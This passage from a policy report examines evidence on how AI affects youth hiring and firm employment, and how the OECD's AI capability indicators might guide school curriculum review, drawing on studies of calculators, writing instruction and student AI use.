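Questions about job cuts can also miss jobs that firms never fill. Among the firms in the OECD surveys that linked staff cuts to AI, 38% had paused hiring, 28% had dismissed people and 31% had done both, according to Kommersant. Nearly half said junior staff had suffered more than experienced staff (47%). If firms adjust mainly by hiring fewer beginners, the effect should appear first among young people.

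Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen first documented this pattern in the United States in August 2025 and updated their results in August 2026. They compared workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations with workers of the same age in less exposed ones. By June 2026, employment in the highly exposed group was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other group, up from 15% a year earlier. According to the Living Library's summary, experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the cause seemed to be reduced hiring, with people leaving or losing jobs contributing little. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people tend to use AI to automate tasks. Like the OECD, they found no displacement across the whole economy.

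Evidence from other countries is mixed. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026) reports that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and that youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure. The OECD (2026) says its evidence does not show that AI caused the worsening job market for young people, which began before large language models came into wide use. This timing is a fair objection to blaming AI for youth unemployment in general, but it does not explain why young Americans in exposed occupations have fallen behind other young Americans.

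The strongest evidence on this step comes from Denmark, where researchers could see which firms had adopted AI. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) links an official survey of firms' technology to monthly records of every wage payment. It compares each firm that first used AI in 2023 with its own earlier employment trend, and then with firms that had not adopted AI. On this measure, employment at the adopters had fallen 11% behind by late 2025. The gap came from reduced hiring, mainly in exposed occupations, and wages did not change.

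The whole effect came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff. The OECD's surveys, by contrast, suggest a greater risk for employees of large firms. The two results may be compatible, since a large firm is more likely to have made at least one cut because of AI, even if the cut affects only a small share of its workforce.

The Danish study also shows a risk in using exposure to predict employment. Exposed industries lost jobs, but Bonin and colleagues could attribute only about a quarter of the loss to AI adoption, so a ministry that attributed the whole decline to AI would have overestimated the effect about fourfold.

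None of this tests the OECD's own AI Capability Gap index. The American research began before the index existed, and no study appears to have compared the index with employment data. The American results can't be assumed to hold for the index, because exposure measures give fairly similar results for clerks but different ones for professionals. A fall in hiring among "exposed" graduates could involve occupations that the OECD considers far beyond AI's capabilities.

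A good test would be difficult to design. Researchers might well find that employment is falling in the occupations with the smallest gaps, but many of these are routine clerical jobs, and computers were taking over record-keeping and calculation long before generative AI. Researchers would need to check whether employment trends changed after AI reached a level that an occupation requires. To do that, they would need regular updates of the ratings, which the OECD has not yet published.

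### Use by governments

No government or public agency appears to have announced a decision based on the indicators or the gap index, such as a change to a training budget. Germany's Federal Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs does support the wider programme to which the indicators belong, AI in Work, Innovation, Productivity and Skills. The OECD expects the programme to complement the ministry's own AI Observatory.

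Politicians still cite older OECD figures. A draft resolution on AI, adopted in September 2026 by a committee of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, cites the OECD's estimate that the occupations at highest risk of automation account for an average of 27% of employment in its member countries (PACE, 2026). That estimate predates the gap index, but a share of all jobs is easier to use in a resolution than an index value of 0.8. Some agencies also have their own measures, such as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), which came out in August, three months after the OECD's index.

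The index is only about six months old, and governments rarely change labour market policy that quickly. The indicators have been available longer, since June 2025, so it is slightly more significant that no known decision has been based on them.

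## Using the indicators to review teaching and the curriculum

The OECD also proposes that education ministries use the indicators to review teaching and the curriculum. According to its 2025 framework, schools may teach differently if AI can do a large part of teachers' work, and they may need different learning goals if AI can do the tasks students will face as adults at work, in their community and in everyday life. Reviewers would decide which goals to keep, revise or drop, and whether to add new ones.

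### What teachers would still do

The OECD suggests that if AI could reliably teach lessons or give feedback, teachers might spend more time mentoring, motivating and dealing with difficult personal situations. This fits the teaching task described earlier, where AI's largest capability gap was in Social interaction. Students who tried one AI assistant found it about as clear and accurate as human assistants but weaker at motivating them and supporting their development, according to Mexico Business News' *OECD: Generative AI Reshapes Education Systems* (2026).

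In practice, instruction and mentoring are hard to separate. A teacher who marks thirty essays finds out who misunderstood the lesson and who has stopped trying, and can then decide whom to talk to. If AI does the marking, the teacher needs another way to find out. The OECD's *Digital Education Outlook 2026* recommends designing AI tools with teachers, so that teachers can monitor students' conversations with the AI and influence how students use it. The OECD also reports robust evidence that inexperienced tutors teach better, and their students learn more, when the tutors use AI tools built for education.

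### Deciding what is worth learning

The OECD has developed its ideas about learning goals further than its ideas about teachers. In November 2025 the AIFS project published *Evolving AI capabilities and the school curriculum*, a working paper by Marc Fuster Rabella. It discusses how AI challenges the human capabilities that schools value, which kinds of knowledge will remain or become important, and how to reorganise curricula in response.

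Fuster Rabella argues that evidence about AI can show which human activities it is able to replicate or transform, but not what is worth teaching, which depends on what schools are for. The paper uses three purposes of education from the theorist Gert Biesta. Qualification gives students the knowledge and skills to function in society. Socialisation introduces them to its norms, values and traditions. Subjectification, Biesta's term for forming an independent person, helps them think critically about their own beliefs and role.

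Suppose a school teaches students to write a formal letter of complaint, which a chatbot can now write for them. The lesson loses some of its value as qualification. But students also learn how to disagree politely with an institution and work out what they object to. A ministry that considered only whether AI can do the task would overlook both benefits.

As AI improves, people who think schools should mainly prepare students for economically useful work have the most to rethink about the curriculum. Those who want schools to pass on academic disciplines, help each child develop or encourage social reform have much less reason to drop a subject because AI has mastered it.

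### The calculator precedent

Schools faced this problem when pocket calculators spread in the 1970s. Critics in the United States feared that students would come to depend on them and never learn basic arithmetic, while supporters wanted to use the time saved for realistic problems. In 1980 the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics recommended less paper-and-pencil calculation with numbers of more than two digits, and more estimation and interpretation of data. The share of middle school students with access to calculators in maths lessons rose from about a fifth in 1986 to 81% by 1992.

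Arithmetic stayed in the curriculum, although calculators could do all of it. Fuster Rabella cites a study of 19 countries and jurisdictions in which arithmetic and algebra changed little over several decades, while topics such as probability and statistics became more prominent. Schools mainly cut the long drills. The council's advice to teach more estimation also suited people who use calculators, because someone who can estimate will notice an answer that is ten times too big.

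US test results from around 2000 suggested that calculators had done little harm. Among fourth-graders, calculator use had no significant relationship with scores, and eighth-graders whose classes used calculators more often tended to score higher. But these are correlations, and stronger classes may have used calculators more.

Fuster Rabella points out that the comparison between calculators and AI has a limit. A calculator does the sums but leaves the student to work out which sums to do, whereas a chatbot can also help with the equivalent step in writing, deciding what to say.

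### Which parts of writing are still basic

Writing involves transcription (handwriting or typing, spelling and punctuation) and composition (planning, drafting and revising). Children who can't yet spell automatically have to think about spelling, and may forget what they wanted to say. In studies, young students produced longer and better texts when they dictated than when they wrote by hand. Fuster Rabella therefore considers letting AI handle transcription, and perhaps even sentence construction, so that lessons can concentrate on ideas, structure and readers.

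In the paper's example, students in grades 4 to 6 write stories about robots. They discuss their ideas and outline the story, and a chatbot writes the first draft. Classmates then comment on the draft, and the students choose which comments the chatbot should act on.

The dictation studies don't support going this far, because a child who dictates a story still composes every sentence, while a child in the robot class may not compose any. Fuster Rabella concedes that learners often clarify their ideas as they put them into sentences, and that removing all such practice would risk losing this benefit.

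One of the three objections the paper considers is that students would need to learn to prompt AI, which could use up the time saved and create new inequalities. Fuster Rabella replies that good prompting resembles good writing, since both require a clear purpose and audience, and that newer models need less careful instructions. Another objection is that students who write less will think and remember less. Fuster Rabella answers that students can also learn by explaining ideas aloud or testing themselves, and that some common kinds of school writing, such as copying down notes word for word, teach them little.

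The third objection, that less writing could harm reading, is the best reason to keep teaching handwriting and spelling to young children, because both help them recognise words. Researchers disagree about whether handwriting helps because of the hand movements or because children see many versions of each letter, which a screen could also show them. Spelling lessons may matter more for reading in English, with its irregular spelling, than in Spanish or Finnish.

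On this evidence, early handwriting and spelling remain basic because they support reading. Planning, evaluating and revising are also still basic, because a writer with a chatbot has to decide what to say and check that the text expresses it. The case for continuing to practise handwriting and spelling is weaker once children read fluently, especially for students with dyslexia, whose trouble with spelling may prevent them from showing what they know. Fuster Rabella suggests that some basics may become "optional for some", but does not say at what age.

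### If AI masters more than writing

The paper then divides human capabilities into three groups. Basic capabilities, such as reading, writing and simple quantitative reasoning, are the ones schools teach to nearly everyone. Professional capabilities, such as medical reasoning or plumbing, are the ones some people learn later. Common capabilities, such as understanding speech, handling objects and getting on with others, develop without much formal teaching. The consequences for schools depend on which group of capabilities AI advances in fastest.

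| Where AI advances fastest | Possible consequence for education |
|---|---|
| Common capabilities | The content stays much the same, but more people need to reach higher levels |
| Either basic or professional capabilities | The balance between the two changes |
| Both basic and professional capabilities | The length, approach and purpose of schooling come into question |

If AI mastered the common capabilities as well, many people could also lose their jobs. Fuster Rabella treats this as a distant possibility but considers it useful for "backcasting", which means imagining a future and working backwards to identify what would have to change first.

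The indicators could in principle help a government tell which scenario is approaching, but the nine scales don't match the three groups. The problem-solving scale covers both professional and everyday reasoning, and the wording of its levels means AI could become much better at professional reasoning without any change in its rating. A ministry relying on that rating would miss the development that matters most for universities and vocational schools.

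### The science education workshop

The OECD tested backcasting at a workshop it held with the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine in Washington on 9 and 10 September 2024. The OECD's *What should teachers teach and students learn in a future of powerful AI?* (2025) presents the results. Seven American experts in science education took part, two of whom had contributed to the Academies' 2012 framework for school science. Four observers from research, philanthropy and government joined them.

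The OECD posed a scenario in which AI would soon surpass even experts at all scientific reasoning and problem solving. Its physical abilities and some of its social abilities would still fall short of people's, so most people could find work. However, nobody could compete with AI at the scientific part of a job.

The experts quickly agreed that schools should educate "competent outsiders", non-specialists who can understand scientific information and judge it critically. Students would learn where scientific knowledge comes from, how to use it in public debates and how far to trust AI, and they would learn to enjoy science. They would not all need to cover every discipline in detail. A unit on sound, for example, could begin with noise from a nearby motorway and how to reduce it, instead of a series of set experiments on waves.

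These goals are similar to those of many school systems, and the experts had already advocated some of them for reasons unrelated to AI. They saw AI as an opportunity to move away from training future scientists and engineers. That change may be right, but the workshop is weak evidence that AI requires it, because people who already wanted it were likely to find support for it in the scenario. Inviting experts who favoured the older emphasis on careers would have been a better test.

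The participants also disputed the OECD's scenario, in which AI would surpass people at all scientific reasoning. According to *What should teachers teach and students learn*, they doubted that AI could solve scientific problems as well as people or invent new theories, and thought the OECD had neglected inequality and political conflict. They rewrote the assumptions so that AI would do many scientific and technical tasks. Their conclusions therefore apply to a less extreme future than the one the OECD proposed.

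### Why people may need skills that AI has

Students may still need to learn skills that AI has, so that they can judge its work. Someone who can't follow an argument will struggle to notice that a chatbot's summary of it leaves out the main objection. The OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*, published in September 2026, gives reason for concern. Average reading scores in OECD countries fell by 28 points between 2015 and 2025, with particularly steep falls since 2022, including in evaluating information and connecting several sources. Only 46% of students said both that they check the credibility of sources and that they trust scientific evidence more than common sense. AI can't fully explain the fall in reading scores, because chatbots weren't widely used for most of the decade.

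A skill may also be necessary for learning a harder one. Fuster Rabella warns that removing a topic without considering what depends on it can leave gaps in students' understanding. But people sometimes assume such a connection without evidence. For example, research on expertise undermined the belief that students had to master calculation by hand before they could learn advanced mathematical concepts. A ministry would therefore have to check each supposed connection separately.

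Finally, people may value knowledge for its own sake. Someone may want to understand evolution even if AI could answer every question about it. This reason holds however highly AI is rated, but it could justify teaching almost any subject, so it does not help a ministry choose between subjects.

### How using AI affects learning

Students who use AI for particular school tasks, such as summarising texts or doing research, score about 20 points lower in science than those who don't, according to the OECD's PISA results. The OECD equates this gap to about a year of schooling. The gap is larger for drafting written assignments, according to *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star. After adjustment for socio-economic status, students who never or almost never used AI for this scored 509, and those who used it daily or almost daily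 scored 481.

The gaps don't show that AI caused the lower scores. Students who already found schoolwork difficult may have been more likely to ask a chatbot for help, and adjusting for family background would not remove that difference. The results also vary with the type of use. According to *Student school life and beyond*, a chapter of the OECD's PISA report, students who used AI weekly for general help with learning did about as well as non-users. Among daily users, those whose lessons regularly asked them to assess AI-generated information scored 13 points higher than the others, The Star reports. This is also a correlation, and advantaged students had more of these lessons.

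*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) comes closer to measuring cause and effect. The study followed 26,811 Chinese students in grades 7 to 12 for 30 months. Because students took up AI at different times, the researchers could compare changes in results after students started using it with changes among those who had not started. Homework scores rose by 18% and homework took 30% less time, but scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. Scores in high-stakes entrance exams fell by 18% and 24%, with the full loss appearing only after about two years.

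The students decided for themselves when to start using AI, so this was not an experiment. If some started just as they were losing interest in school, part of the decline attributed to AI might have happened anyway. But the comparison rules out one simple explanation of the PISA gap, that AI users were weaker students to begin with.

FutureEd's *From the Field* (2026) describes a study by Rismanchian and colleagues of supervised maths placement tests. After ChatGPT's release, the share of word problems that students answered correctly fell from about 80% to about 60%. Results on graphing problems, which were harder to give to a chatbot, did not fall. A general decline in maths skills would probably have lowered both.

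Studies that give some students a chatbot and later take it away isolate AI's effect even better. The OECD's 2026 *Outlook* reports that in several studies, students with access to general-purpose chatbots produced better work than their peers, but the advantage disappeared or reversed in exams without AI. Tools designed or used for teaching tended to produce lasting gains. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* (2026) similarly contrasts the Bank's own controlled projects, which improved learning, with the unsupervised use in the Chinese study, and warns that the harm from such use could outweigh those gains.

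Together, these studies make a good case that students who let AI do their practice for them often fail to learn the skill. This weakens Fuster Rabella's argument that schools will adapt to AI much as they did to search engines. The OECD now advises that students develop skills first without generative AI, then with educational AI tools and only then with general-purpose chatbots. The robot-story lesson would fit this order only if the children could already write a story themselves.

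A ministry can't use the studies to decide which skills to keep, though. The studies measure what students can do without AI, so a fall in scores matters only if people will need the skill without AI, or need it to learn or judge something else. A ministry with good reason to stop teaching a skill would expect students to get worse at it.

### The cost of keeping every goal

Keeping a goal also takes up school time, which is limited. An hour of spelling practice a week over a 38-week school year takes 38 hours that a class could otherwise spend planning and revising its writing. Calculators were attractive partly because cutting drills left room for other mathematics. AI also brings new goals that need time, such as those in the AI literacy framework for schools that the OECD published in 2026, described in Digital Watch's *OECD publishes AI literacy framework for schools*.

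Struggling students can lose the most when schools insist that everyone master a mechanical skill before attempting anything more interesting, because some may never get past that skill. Fuster Rabella describes how manual arithmetic once kept some students from progressing in maths, because they failed assessments or became anxious, and how calculators helped to remove the barrier.

Checking AI's work can take less skill than doing the work, so the need to check it doesn't alone justify keeping a whole topic. A person can check a calculator by estimating, without being fast at long division. Someone who checks an AI translation needs to understand both languages but may not need to write elegantly in both. Reviewers could ask how much of a skill people need to notice a serious mistake, and keep at least that much.

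### Who should decide what

The indicators could help reviewers at the start by showing which adult tasks AI can do reliably and what it still lacks. They also encourage reviewers to look ahead. A child who started school at six in 2026 will turn 18 in 2038, so the levels above AI's current rating may matter more to that child's curriculum than the rating itself. But the scales give no dates for reaching those levels, so a ministry would have to plan for several possibilities.

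The OECD's two worked examples do not show how well the indicators would work for reviewing teaching and the curriculum, because neither used the published ratings to describe what AI can do. The workshop took place while the OECD was still developing the indicators, and it used a scenario written for the event. The writing study relied on research about language models and a list of things ChatGPT can do. That list was probably more useful than a single Language rating, which does not separate spelling from planning an argument.

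The next part of the review would have to draw on curriculum theory and research on learning to establish, for example, which topics depend on others, when children should learn them and how much practice they need. The public should decide what schools are for. Seven science educators can propose that schools put citizenship ahead of scientific careers, but parents, students and employers may disagree. The OECD accepts that the indicators can't settle such questions of value.

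The policymaker at the 2024 workshop described curriculum development by consensus as inclusive but too slow for technological change, and preferred "good solutions now rather than great solutions later". A ministry could move faster on decisions that are easy to reverse, such as guidance on when students may use a chatbot for a first draft, which could change every year as evidence comes in. Dropping handwriting would be much harder to undo, since a generation of children would have missed it before anyone knew the result.
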